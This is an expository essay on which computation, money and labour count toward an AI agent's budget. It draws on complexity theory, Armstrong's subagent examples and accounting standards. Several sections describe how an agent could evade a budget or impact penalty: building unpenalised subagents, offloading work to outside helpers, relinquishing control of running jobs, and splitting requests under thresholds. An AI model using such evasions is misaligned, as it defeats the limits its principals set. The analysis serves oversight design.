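# What counts as an AI agent's computation and resources when it acts through tools and people

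## What an agent's budget is meant to limit

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing actions, including the use of tools. Most current agents are built around a language model. A surrounding program sends the model an instruction and a description of the tools it may use. The model outputs an action, such as a web search or a computer command, and the program carries it out and returns the result. This loop repeats until the model indicates that the task is finished or something external stops it. The whole process, from instruction to stop, is called a run. The agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The principal sets the budget, a stated upper limit on one or more resources that the run may use.

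Foster (2026) writes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, "A process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." The author of a conventional program fixes its steps in advance, so somebody can estimate the resources they will use before it runs. An agent picks its steps while it runs, and tools let it take many of them outside its own program, such as starting other programs, renting servers, querying another company's model or emailing a person. Foster's example is an agent monitoring a company's cloud servers that detects an anomaly, then provisions more machines and calls diagnostic tools on its own initiative. The company sees the cost after the agent has overrun the budget.

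How much a run used depends on what is counted. The agent's own computation is the processing that its model and programs do on the hardware assigned to the run. Its commanded resources are all the computation, labour and money that its actions put to work on its task, wherever they are. An accounting boundary is the rule for which of these the agent's budget must cover, and a meter is the mechanism that records the use of a resource. A limit such as "at most 2 million tokens" is not definite until somebody states the boundary.

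### Tasks, effort and the broomstick

The idea of an AI that does a bounded job and then stops is older than language-model agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defined this kind of job in *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Arbital. A task is a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task, because more effort always yields more paperclips.

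The entry's more instructive example is the broomstick in Disney's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, which Mickey Mouse enchants to fill a cauldron and which floods the workshop. Suppose the broom is a program that chooses the plan with the highest expected score, and the score is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm and 0 otherwise. This looks like a task because it concerns one cauldron, it has a deadline, and a few buckets of water are enough for the top score.

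But the score is always 0 or 1, so a plan's expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full, and that probability never reaches 1. The broom's camera might be faulty, or its memory might hold an error. Statisticians call the principle of not assigning certainty to a matter of fact Cromwell's rule. If "fill the cauldron and stop" has an expected score of 0.999, then "fill it and add another bucket" might have 0.9991, and some more laborious plan will score higher still. The program therefore takes the most effortful plan that its resources allow. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk at Google that uses the same example, Soares (2017) says that we wanted a system that would "not try too hard".

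An obvious repair is to have the broom accept the first plan it finds with an expected score of at least 0.95. Arbital's entry tentatively judges ("we think") that this version does qualify as a task. The threshold removes the pressure towards ever more effort, but it doesn't limit how much effort a plan can use. The rule would still allow the broom to flood the whole workshop, since that plan also scores at least 0.95. Limiting effort takes a second condition, roughly "and effort no greater than *B*", which requires specifying what units *B* is in and whose effort it covers.

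The cartoon shows why the second part is hard. When Mickey tries to destroy the broom, it repairs itself and, in Arbital's retelling, begins to build subagents, which are further agents that take on part of its task. Soares describes a broom that technically suspends when its suspend button is pressed, while a child agent it has built keeps filling the cauldron. A meter on the original broom would then register no effort, even though the water kept coming. The same problem can arise inside the broom, since a broom with a perfectly bounded goal might contain a subprocess that improves memory efficiency as far as possible. Arbital's *Limited AGI* therefore calls for bounded wanting and trying at every level of the system's internal organisation.

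### Three purposes of a budget

Most principals who set a budget today are worried about the bill. *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that companies overran their budgets after AI developers moved to charging by the token, the small chunk of text that a language model reads or writes. *OpenAI slashes prices for Luna and Terra AI models* (The Indian Express, July 2026) described token prices falling while the cost of completing a task rose and became harder to predict. A budget meant to control costs can count only what the principal is charged for. It can leave out free services and volunteers' time, since these add nothing to the bill.

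Cost control needs something outside the agent that can end the run, because agents forecast their own spending badly. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs without any budget, replayed each one up to successive points, and asked the same model how much more it would need to finish. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. For all twenty pairings of five models with four test environments, the forecasts were too low more often than too high. On runs that eventually failed, the models still put feasibility above 70% after 60% of the budget had gone. The forecasts have some use, since stopping whenever the model declared the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, but they don't replace a hard stop. Even *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to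 Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), which trains agents to work within whatever budget they get, concludes that a strict budget in deployment still requires a cutoff.

Researchers, by contrast, set budgets so that they can compare agents that had equal means. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gives each agent one Nvidia A100 (a chip for running neural networks), 8 processor cores, 64 GB of memory, a time budget and a budget for calls to a language model. The call budget includes the calls that power the agent itself, and the run ends when either budget is exhausted. For this purpose, the rule should be the same for every agent, and researchers accept quite coarse rules. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) counts every successful tool call as 1 and every failed call as 0, however much work the call involves. *R³-Bench* (2026), where an agent spreads one budget over several problems, counts a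 command that computes anything as one action, however many operations it contains, and doesn't count bookkeeping.

If agents are allowed the same number of commands, one that packs a lot of computation into each command gets more from its budget than one that works in small steps, so part of a difference in scores may come from packing. Counts also can't be compared across tests. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), a controlling model hands work to "workers". A worker is a single model call on the text problems, but on the programming test it is an agent that makes many calls.

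One purpose of a budget is to limit how much an agent can bring about. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an advanced AI that carries out orders of limited scope, and counts it as a safety advantage that its makers could in principle restrict its power to what the orders require. A budget that counts only what the principal is billed for does not serve this purpose. If an agent gets a stranger's idle server to compute for it, the principal pays nothing extra, but the agent can do more than the budget was supposed to allow.

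Even a budget that counts all of an agent's computation limits its effects only indirectly, since deleting a database may take a few dozen tokens. Foster separates what an agent can do from what its principal has authorised it to do. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, applies the same distinction to budgets, which limit how much permitted work may run but don't give permission for it. A principal who wants to contain an agent needs both a budget and limits on permissions. The three purposes require budgets to cover different things, so the candidate boundary rules, which range from the agent's own hardware to everything it sets in motion, can't be ranked without saying what the budget is for.

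### Units, and what each one misses

Floating-point operations are the closest thing to a physical measure of computation. Each is a single arithmetical step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have fractional parts. By a common rule of thumb, a language model performs about two of them per active parameter for every token, so a model with 100 billion active parameters would use roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations on 1.2 million tokens. Customers of a commercial model seldom know its parameter count, which they would need to make this estimate. Counting these operations is also a poor way to measure work such as searching a database, which moves a lot of data but does little floating-point arithmetic.

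Tokens are much easier to count, because the model's provider reports them with each response, but the count for the same content can vary between models. According to Anthropic's *Pricing* page, which covers the company's Claude models, the definition of the same text-editing tool takes up 745 tokens on older models and 974 on newer ones. A larger problem is that tokens measure only the text passing through a model. A program that computes for an hour and prints one number adds only a handful of tokens, as does a purchase order. Lin and colleagues keep a separate "external" budget for this reason. In their warehouse simulation, an agent buys and allocates stock over 24 weeks, and its decisions commit dollars, weeks and storage space as well as using tokens.

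A machine-hour is one machine occupied for one hour, regardless of its size or how busy it is. Elapsed time doesn't reflect how many machines run in parallel, so a hundred machines running for a minute count the same as one. Anthropic charges $0.08 per hour of running time for its hosted agents, which excludes time spent waiting for a person's next message. A budget based on running time measured this way would not count the time a person spends working out an answer for the agent.

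A budget in dollars puts different kinds of resources on one scale, but it measures what they cost rather than how much the agent uses. When OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% in July 2026, the same budget for Luna bought five times as many tokens. A dollar budget also leaves out anything free. For instance, Anthropic doesn't charge separately for running code when the request also includes its web search tool, so a run can use machine time that the budget doesn't count.

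Hours of human work are the only unit here that measures labour directly. An hour counts the same whether a specialist or a novice works it, and software meters record these hours only if people report their time.

List prices give a rough comparison of these units. The table uses Anthropic's prices from November 2026 and those on OpenAI's *Pricing* page from September 2026. Input is text that the model reads, and output is text that it writes. A container is an isolated part of a server where an agent can run programs.

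| Resource | List price | What one dollar buys |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | $0.10 input, $0.50 output per million tokens | 10 million tokens of input or 2 million of output |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 input, $20 output per million tokens | 250,000 of input or 50,000 of output |
| GPT-6 Astra (short prompts) | $10 input, $50 output per million tokens | 100,000 of input or 20,000 of output |
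| Anthropic container, beyond the free allowance | $0.05 per hour | 20 hours |
| OpenAI container, 1 GB of memory | $0.03 per 20 minutes | about 11 hours |
| OpenAI container, 64 GB of memory | $1.92 per 20 minutes | about 10 minutes |
| OpenAI training time for its o4-mini model | $100 per hour | 36 seconds |

One machine-hour therefore costs anywhere from five cents to $5.76 for containers alone. Neither company lists a rental price for a bare accelerator, the kind of chip that runs large models. The training price comes closest, but it covers a whole service, so it can't be used as the price of a chip. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, a dollar buys two minutes of human work.

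### A delivery run

In an invented example, a delivery firm gives an agent a budget of 2 million tokens and 1 machine-hour to plan the next day's routes for 40 vans. When the agent stops, its own meter reads 1.2 million tokens (60% of the allowance) and 0.8 machine-hours (80%).

Suppose 1 million of those tokens were input and 200,000 were output. At the listed prices, without discounts, the firm would owe $0.20 to run the agent on Haiku 5.5 or $8 to run it on Opus 5.5. The 0.8 machine-hours would add $0.04 on Anthropic's container or $4.61 on OpenAI's largest. The firm's accountant would want these dollar figures, which can't be worked out from the token count alone.

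Both readings may be accurate, but they cover only the agent's own computation, which is the text its model processed and the time it used on the machine the firm assigned to it. If the agent had sent the hardest part of the routing to a commercial optimisation service, or had persuaded a dispatcher to rework ten of the schedules by hand, neither reading would include the service's machine-hours or the dispatcher's time, and a complete ledger could look very different.

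## Why a cap on the agent's own computing does not cap what it can get done

When the delivery agent sends a routing problem to an outside service, a cap on its own computation limits the result only if requesting the work, or checking it, takes about as much computation as doing it. For many problems, requesting and checking both take far less, for reasons explained by theory that predates AI agents.

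### Questions that cost one step

The mathematician Alan Turing described an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols according to a fixed table of rules, and proved that there are questions no such machine can answer. For example, no machine can decide, for every machine whose description it receives, whether that machine will print digits forever. His later paper *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939) supposes that a machine also has "a kind of oracle", an unspecified outside source that answers any question of this sort correctly.

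An oracle machine follows its table of rules except in one state. Before entering that state, it writes a question on its tape, and the oracle's yes or no then determines the next state. Writing the question takes ordinary moves, but getting the answer takes only one, however hard the question is. Turing showed that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is equivalent to a question the oracle could answer, so a count of the machine's moves would include just one for that answer.

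Turing showed that even an oracle machine cannot tell which oracle machines print digits for ever. If one could, it could be used to build a new machine whose *n*th digit is the opposite (0 for 1, 1 for 0) of the *n*th digit printed by the *n*th machine on the list of those that do. The new machine would also print for ever, so it would be on the list, say at place *K*, and its *K*th digit would have to be the opposite of itself. What a machine can do with outside help therefore depends on the helper, and cannot be determined from the number of moves the machine itself makes.

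Turing adds that the oracle "cannot be a machine", so no agent will have this one. But the same accounting applies to weaker helpers, such as a larger language model or a table of answers that somebody computed in advance. Suppose the total distance for the delivery firm's 40 vans is a whole number of kilometres below 4,096. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding the shortest set of routes. But if a helper can answer "is there a plan of at most *L* kilometres?", the agent can ask about 2,047, then about the middle of whichever half remains, and so on. After 12 questions it knows the shortest distance exactly, and the only computing it has done itself is to halve the range each time.

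### Solving and checking

Unlike Turing's oracle, which is always right, a real helper can be mistaken or dishonest, so a careful agent has to check the helper's answers. If checking an answer took as much computation as solving the problem, a cap on the agent's own computation would still limit what it could get done.

RSA-250 is a 250-digit number from a list of challenges meant to gauge the security of RSA encryption, which depends on the difficulty of splitting large numbers into their prime factors. *Factorization of RSA-250* (Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, 2020) reports its two factors, each 125 digits long. Finding them took roughly 2,700 core-years, the work one 2.1 GHz Intel Xeon processor core would do in 2,700 years. About 2,450 core-years went to sieving, a search for a very large number of numerical relations, and 250 to the matrix calculation that combines them. *RSA-250 Factored*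 (Schneier, 2020) reports that tens of thousands of machines shared the work over a few months.

Anyone can check the result by multiplying the two factors. The method taught in school takes 125 × 125 = 15,625 single-digit products, plus some additions. Even at an inefficient ten processor cycles per product, the same core would finish in under a tenth of a millisecond. Finding the factors took about 10¹⁵ times as long.

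The request is also short, because the number and an instruction to factor it fit in about 300 characters. An agent could therefore get 2,700 core-years of work done using several hundred tokens and a moment of machine time, without having to trust whoever did the work.

Nobody has proved that factoring is inherently hard, so the ratio reflects the methods in use in 2020. People also keep factoring larger numbers. In September 2026, *New RSA number factored* (Cook) reported that Eric Lu had factored the 260-digit RSA-260. But many problems outside number theory are also harder to solve than to check. For example, anyone can check a proposed set of delivery routes by confirming that it visits every address and adding up the distances.

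If the helper answers "yes" to one of the 12 routing questions, it can prove this by producing the plan. A "no" is harder to support because no single plan shows that all the others are longer, and checking them one by one would be at least as much work as the original problem.

### How a weak checker can test a strong helper

An interactive proof can be used to check answers like that "no". The checker asks the helper a series of questions, some chosen at random, and accepts the claim only if the replies are consistent with one another. IP is the class of problems that can be checked in this way with the checker's running time growing only polynomially with the length of the problem (like *n*² or *n*³, as opposed to 2ⁿ). PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomially growing memory, however long it runs. Shamir (1992) proved in *IP = PSPACE* that the two classes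 are the same.

PSPACE includes the questions of whether a shorter plan exists and which player wins certain long board games under perfect play. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Lecture 14*, compare the theorem to such games and find it surprising that a checker who makes only random choices can establish as much as an opponent who plays cleverly.

The method turns the claim into arithmetic. In a toy version of the routing problem, let 40 yes-or-no choices determine a plan, which gives 2⁴⁰ or about 1.1 trillion plans. Let *f* be a polynomial in 40 variables that equals 1 when the choices describe a valid plan under the target distance and 0 when they don't. "No such plan exists" then means that the sum of *f* over all the plans is 0. The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised shortly before Shamir's result, tests a claimed sum as follows, with all arithmetic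 done modulo a large prime *p*:

1. The helper sends a polynomial *g* in one variable and claims that it is the sum of *f* over all settings of the other 39 choices. The checker confirms that *g*(0) + *g*(1) equals the claimed total.
2. The checker picks a random number *r* below *p* and sets the first variable to *r*. The claim is now that the sum over the remaining 39 choices equals *g*(*r*).
3. The two repeat this for each variable in turn. When all 40 have values, the checker computes *f* at that one point and compares the result with the helper's last claim.

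A helper that starts with a false total has to send a false *g*, because the true one wouldn't add up to that total. Two different polynomials of degree at most *d* agree at no more than *d* values, so the false *g* and the true one almost always differ at a random *r*. The helper then has to defend another false claim, with one fewer variable. If *d* is 100 and *p* is 2⁶¹ − 1, the chance that a false total survives all 40 rounds is below one in 500 trillion. The checker handles 40 small polynomials without examining the trillion plans.

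But an honest helper has to add up the trillion terms. In the early protocols generally, the helper's work grows faster than any polynomial, even if the original problem was fairly easy. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, the full version of work they first presented in 2008, removed this obstacle for a large class of ordinary computations. They had in mind cheap devices connected to stronger computers, such as a sensor that has to check an access card but is too weak to do the cryptography. They also wanted to help volunteer projects such as SETI@home, which sends pieces of a large computation to strangers' machines and can't assume every stranger is honest.

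Their protocol treats the computation as a circuit, a network of elementary operations arranged in layers. The helper states the output, and a sum-check reduces this to a claim about the layer before it. The helper and checker repeat this layer by layer until they reach the input, which the checker can examine directly. For an input of length *n* and a circuit with *d* layers, the checker's running time is *n* multiplied by a polynomial in *d* and log *n*, and the helper's is polynomial in the size of the circuit. One pass accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/2, and 20 independent passes bring this below one in a million.

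The guarantee holds however powerful a dishonest helper is. An agent with a small cap could therefore accept work from a far stronger system it has no reason to trust. But the helper has to take part in the protocol, so the agent can't use it with a service that only returns answers.

### Armstrong's subagents

A helper need not exist before the run begins, because the agent can build one. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, examined this possibility for impact measures, which are penalties meant to keep an AI from having too large an effect on the world. One of them, attainable utility, treats an agent's power as its ability to achieve many different goals and penalises actions that change this ability. For an action *a* in a situation *s*, the penalty is

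penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

where *Q*ᵢ is the score the agent could expect on goal *i* if it took the action and then pursued that goal as well as possible, and ∅ stands for doing nothing.

Armstrong's clearest example is in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*. A robot gets a reward when a blue button at the far end of a long corridor is pressed down. Alcoves along the corridor give any robot that reaches them the permanent ability to teleport, which makes it very powerful in this small world. The penalty uses one other goal, a red button that a robot can reach only by teleporting. Moving closer to an alcove makes the red button easier to reach, so it incurs a penalty. The robot starts two moves from the nearest alcove, and if the penalty is large enough, it zigzags down the corridor so that it always stays two moves away from the alcoves.

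The penalty no longer works as its designers intended if the robot can build a second robot from parts lying nearby. The first robot stays two moves from an alcove throughout the construction, so its own ability to reach the red button doesn't change. Then it does nothing for ever, which by definition incurs no penalty. The second robot walks to the alcove, acquires the power to teleport and presses the blue button. This plan is better whenever the walk would take three turns longer than building the second robot.

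The penalty fails because the formula covers what the first robot could do if it changed its goal, but not what the second robot could do. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong considers adding the subagent's abilities to the sum and finds that this requires defining a subagent, which is hard. The first robot could get the same result by setting a boulder rolling, and it makes little sense to ask what the boulder would do if it had other goals.

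The same post shows that the first robot has to give up some control over the second, its subagent, to avoid the penalty. If the subagent obeyed every order, the first robot could send it to the red button with a shout, so the subagent's power would count as the first robot's own and trigger the penalty. A cap on an agent's own computation is easier to get around, because the agent can keep full control of a subagent that runs on other hardware while recording almost no computation of its own.

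Armstrong also found that subagents let an agent become stronger than the penalty was meant to allow, but not weaker. A budget is an upper limit, so it is the kind of rule that subagents can get around.

His examples are small grid worlds, and he acknowledges that a realistic penalty covering many goals would put many more constraints on the subagent. He still expects a capable agent to satisfy them, since he found ways around the simpler versions himself. His result shows that an agent searching for the plan with the best score after penalties would have a way around the penalty, but it doesn't show how often present-day agents would look for one.

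Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital entry *Limited AGI* gives a reason to expect agents to look for resources outside the cap. It notes that a task of limited scope may need only limited material and cognitive powers, but lists as an obstacle that increasing these powers is "instrumentally convergent", meaning that it helps with almost any goal. Yudkowsky concludes that designers would presumably have to prevent such increases in many separate places. The entry offers no experimental evidence for this, and it is about advanced systems that pursue goals consistently. An agent that accepts the first adequate plan has less reason to gather more resources. But a narrow cap creates a separate incentive to use outside resources, because it limits only the agent's own work. An agent trained to save its own tokens could learn to hand work to other systems or people without any general tendency to acquire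 power.

### What a weak agent can't hand over

An agent with very little computation of its own might be unable to use any of this, because it needs some computation to say what it wants done, find a suitable helper and recognise a good answer. If harder tasks require more of this computation, a cap on the agent's own computation does limit what it can get done, though less tightly than it seems to.

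Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem makes part of this objection precise. Their checker has to read the input, so its work grows with the length of the problem even if it delegates the whole solution. The circuit also needs a short description that the checker can use without writing the circuit out. Otherwise, the checker must do preparatory work proportional to the circuit's full size, which is the work that delegation was supposed to save. In the delivery example, an agent whose computing cap is too low for it to read all the addresses can't check that a plan visits them.

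The agent can sometimes avoid reading the input too. By the same theorem, if the checker can query a suitably encoded copy of the input, its work grows only with the number of layers and the logarithm of the circuit's size. Someone has to prepare that copy, and the checker has to trust it. In everyday use, an agent can send a helper the location of a file and have the helper read it.

Giving instructions can take little effort. The programmer Simon Willison describes a coding agent that wrote instructions for a subagent. The subagent searched the code of his website for a few seconds and returned a report with everything the first agent needed to start editing. Willison thinks that models generally write such instructions well. This is one person's experience with one search, but the task was ordinary and had no exact specification of the kind the mathematical results require.

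The choice of helper matters less when the agent can easily check the helper's work, because it then only has to make another request if the work is bad. If checking is hard, the agent may be relying on something that works towards a different end. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay about agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats this as a problem for the agent itself, which has to avoid creating intelligent subsystems or keep them "weak, contained, or aligned fully" with its goals.

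Checking a helper's answer also saves little computing for some exactly defined problems. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of searching for very large primes, where a volunteer might wrongly report that a range of numbers contains none. They note that verifying the output of the standard deterministic primality tests was not much faster than running the tests again. Long sequential computations are also hard to check, because the checker's time grows with the number of layers in the computation. A simulation in which each of a billion steps needs the previous step's result has at least a billion layers. Later protocols by Kalai, Raz and Rothblum cover these computations, but they rely on cryptographic assumptions and so lose the guarantee against a helper with unlimited computing power.

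The objection is strongest when nobody can state exactly what a correct answer is, as with a legal opinion, a market forecast or a plan for reorganising a depot. No protocol can certify that such work is good, so the agent has to judge it with its own computation, pay for a second opinion it can't fully assess either, or accept it without checking.

But this limits what the agent can reliably get done, and a principal may care more about the effects of the agent's actions. A helper can carry out a badly specified request competently and at great length, even if the agent can't evaluate the outcome. Mickey Mouse had the skill to enchant the broom but not to stop it. For a principal who wants to contain an agent's effects, a weak agent directing a strong helper may be worse than a strong agent working alone, because nobody competent is supervising the work.

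A narrow cap still limits spending on the agent's own model and how often the agent can correct its helpers. If each exchange took 500 tokens, for instance, the delivery agent's 2 million tokens would allow at most 4,000 exchanges. That would constrain work that needs constant guidance, but would put almost no constraint on a problem like RSA-250. If the agent runs on a machine with no outside connections, and nobody acts on its output before it stops, it has no outside resources to command during the run, so a cap on its own computation covers everything the run uses.

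## Choosing a rule for what belongs to the agent

An agent with an outside connection can command resources that its own meters don't register, so its principal needs a boundary that reaches beyond the assigned hardware. There are five main candidates:

- The *hardware rule* charges the agent for computation on the machines assigned to its run.
- The *payment rule* charges it for whatever it buys with its principal's money.
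- The *request rule* charges it for work that it starts or asks for, including work that its helpers start or ask for in turn.
- The *control rule* charges it for work that it can direct or stop, for as long as it can do so.
- The *dependence rule* charges it for everything without which its result would have been worse.

The delivery run shows how much these rules differ. The agent's own meters read 1.2 million tokens and 0.8 machine-hours. Suppose it also started a subagent on one of the firm's idle servers, which processed 600,000 tokens at no extra cost. It sent the part of the job covering the old town's narrow streets to another company's model, which processed 300,000 tokens for $3, and it paid a freelance dispatcher $60 to spend two hours checking the plan. It looked up driving times in a table that another team had spent 50 machine-hours computing the month before. It also started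 a traffic simulation on a rented server at $0.50 an hour, and the simulation kept running for ten hours after the agent delivered its plan and stopped.

| Resource | Hardware rule | Payment rule | Request rule | Control rule | Dependence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent on an idle server | nothing | nothing | 600,000 tokens | 600,000 tokens | 600,000 tokens, if the plan uses its routes |
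| Another company's model | only the text exchanged | $3 | 300,000 tokens | unclear | 300,000 tokens, plus the model's training |
| Freelance dispatcher | only the text exchanged | $60 | 2 hours | unclear | 2 hours, plus her schooling |
| Stored table of driving times | only the lookup | nothing | nothing | nothing | 50 machine-hours |
| Simulation left running | nothing | $5 | 10 machine-hours | nothing once the agent stops | nothing |

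No rule covers all five items. The request rule misses the stored table because neither the agent nor its helpers asked for it. The dependence rule, despite seeming the widest, misses the simulation, which finished too late to affect the plan. Two entries are unclear because the agent can cancel a request to the model or the dispatcher but can't decide how either does the work.

### Errors in both directions

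Under the hardware rule, the delivery agent used 1.2 million of the 2 million tokens it was allowed. Under the request rule, it used 2.1 million and exceeded its limit, assuming that the three models' tokens are comparable. Whether the agent stayed within its limit therefore depends on the rule, and the limit doesn't specify which rule to use.

The dependence rule, by contrast, counts too much. The plan would have been worse without street maps, satellite navigation and the internet, so the rule counts the resources used to build all of them as the agent's. Every run would then exceed every budget, and the total would be nearly the same for an efficient agent and a wasteful one. Somebody could add a cut-off, perhaps excluding anything more than a year old, but the cut-off would then mostly determine what counts.

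The dependence rule can also count too little. Suppose the agent had started two subagents on the same northern routes and both had returned equally good plans. Removing either one alone would have left the result unchanged, so the rule counts neither, though together they used 1.2 million tokens. Someone applying the rule could instead test the removal of every combination of resources, but 20 resources have more than a million combinations (2²⁰), and each test would mean repeating the run.

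The rule can instead count only the work that would not have been done without the run. This version excludes the internet, which would exist anyway, and includes the simulation and both subagents. It is close to the definition of commanded resources, but it requires knowing what would have happened without the run. For instance, the dispatcher might have checked the plan anyway.

The request rule is a practical substitute because requests usually leave a record. It attributes too much to the agent when the work would have happened anyway, and too little when the agent gets work done without requesting it, for example by taking over a running program.

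### How companies count emissions

Companies that report their greenhouse gas emissions have a similar problem, since a factory can lower the emissions from its own chimney by buying parts it used to make. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used set of standards for this reporting, divides emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 covers direct emissions from sources the company owns or controls, scope 2 covers emissions from generating the energy it buys, and scope 3 covers all other indirect emissions in its value chain. For a delivery firm, the diesel its vans burn falls under scope 1, the depot's electricity under scope 2, and the manufacture of the vans under scope 3. The current standard requires companies to report scopes 1 and 2 but gives them flexibility over scope 3.

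A company has to decide which operations are its own before it can sort its emissions. It can choose between equity share, which counts each operation in proportion to the company's ownership, and control, which counts an operation in full if the company controls it and leaves it out otherwise. Control can be financial or operational.

Equity share and operational control each avoid double counting only if everyone uses the same method. Suppose two firms share a depot that emits 1,000 tonnes a year. Firm A owns 60%, while firm B owns 40% and operates it. If both use equity share, they report 600 and 400 tonnes. If both use operational control, B reports 1,000 and A reports none. Either way, the total is 1,000. But if A uses equity share and B uses operational control, they report 1,600 tonnes between them, and if they swap methods, they report only 400.

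GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025) provisionally proposes to drop equity share. Only 2% of the companies that publicly disclosed emissions in 2023 to CDP, an organisation that collects environmental data, used this method. Companies would have to use control, preferably financial control, so that their emissions reports cover the same entities as their accounts. If a company part-owned an operation without controlling it, the company would report its share of the emissions under scope 3. The proposal is not final, and in July 2026 GHG Protocol (2026) announced that it would merge its corporate standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization, with a public consultation planned for the second quarter of 2027.

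Scope 3 counts the same emissions repeatedly by design. A haulier's exhaust fumes are its own scope 1 emissions and also fall under scope 3 for the companies whose goods it carries. Gillenwater (2024), in *Myth busting*, rejects the common claim that scope 3 makes up most of a company's emissions, because many companies report the same tonnes and some categories put a product's lifetime emissions into a single year. He traces the problem to basing responsibility on what a company could influence, which makes everyone responsible for everything and so "effectively assigns no one responsibility for anything". He still thinks a scope 3 survey is useful for finding where the large emissions are.

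His objection applies almost unchanged to the dependence rule. If a thousand agents use the same table of driving times, their accounts under that rule total 50,000 machine-hours for work that took 50. An agent's accountant can still use the idea of scopes by listing the agent's own computation, bought services and everything else in separate columns, without adding them together. GHG Protocol is considering similar separate statements for physical emissions, for market instruments such as certificates, and for the effects of a company's actions.

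The revision would also let companies leave out small sources, with a 1% threshold for each of scopes 1 and 2. A budget could also use this rule, as long as the 1% applied to all the omitted items together. If it applied to each item separately, an agent could split a large job into hundreds of requests, each too small to count.

### The control test in financial accounting

Financial accountants have a stricter definition of control. IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011) determines which companies a parent company must include in its group accounts. An investor controls another company only if it meets three conditions:

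1. It has power over the company, meaning existing rights that let it direct the activities that most affect the company's returns.
2. Its own returns vary with the company's performance.
3. It can use its power to affect those returns.

Under IFRS 10, an investor can have power without ever having used it, but rights that only protect their holder don't give the holder power. A lender's right to step in if the borrower breaks the terms of a loan can be one of these protective rights. The delivery agent's ability to cancel the dispatcher's job is similar, because the agent can end her work but can't tell her how to check a route. If the control rule uses "control" in the IFRS 10 sense, the word "stop" must be removed from the rule, and the dispatcher falls outside the boundary.

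The standard also limits how far control extends through a contract. The committee that interprets it considered a company set up to lease a single asset to a single customer, and concluded that the customer's right to use the asset would not typically, by itself, give the customer control of the company. By analogy, when an agent rents a server or calls a model, the provider's other work doesn't count as the agent's.

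A company's accounts still include what it pays suppliers, because their bills appear as expenses. Financial accounting thus applies the control rule to subsidiaries and the payment rule to suppliers. If the delivery firm did the same for its agent, it would record the subagent's 600,000 tokens in full, along with $3 for the outside model, $60 for the dispatcher and $5 for the simulation. Combining the rules counts more than either rule alone, but it still leaves out free help from anyone the agent doesn't control.

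IFRS 10 prevents most double counting by allowing a company only one controller. If two investors can direct the company only by acting together, neither controls it alone, and each accounts for its interest under other standards. Accountants also cancel out sales between companies in the same group, so an internal transfer doesn't look like new revenue. Adding a subsidiary's total to its parent's consolidated total would still count the subsidiary twice. The same mistake is easy to make with agents, since a subagent's tokens can appear both in its own log and in the log of the agent that started it.

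However, the test doesn't transfer directly to AI agents. Under IFRS 10, somebody who exercises decision-making rights on another's behalf is an agent in the legal sense and does not control the company. By that reasoning, an AI agent controls nothing, and its principal controls whatever the agent directs. To use the test, an accountant has to treat the principal and the agent as one party and replace financial returns with progress on the task.

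The standard includes a company in the group accounts only while the parent controls it. This suits annual accounts, but an agent could use the rule to get around its budget. It could start a long job and then give up its ability to stop the job, and the rest of the work would no longer count as its own. Armstrong's first robot did much the same when it gave up control of its subagent to avoid the penalty.

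### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have argued about a related question since Andy Clark and David Chalmers published *The Extended Mind* in 1998. In the paper's main example, two people want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes there too.

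Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened his notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. More generally, they argue that if a process would count as thinking inside the head, being outside it is no reason to exclude it. The notebook qualifies, unlike just any book Otto might consult, because he always has it at hand, finds things in it easily and trusts what it contains without checking. The entries are also there because he once accepted them as true, although Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this condition is necessary.

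Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that this confuses causing a process with being part of it, a mistake they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the temperature of the room changes, but the bending doesn't extend into the room. Similarly, the notebook can affect what Otto thinks without being part of his thinking. They also hold that thought involves states whose meaning doesn't depend on convention, whereas the words in Otto's notebook mean something only because people have agreed on what they mean.

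Clark has replied that the argument rests on the notebook's role in guiding what Otto does, not just on the causal link. The dispute depends largely on how closely the notebook has to resemble memory. Adams and Aizawa point out that human memory has detailed regularities that a notebook lacks, such as better recall of the first and last items on a list. Clark and Chalmers need only a broad similarity in how the information is used.

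A budget can include resources that aren't part of the agent, so we can draw one up without settling where the agent ends. A delivery firm budgets for diesel without thinking of it as part of the driver. Even if Adams and Aizawa are entirely right, the 300,000 tokens that another company's model processed may still belong in the agent's budget.

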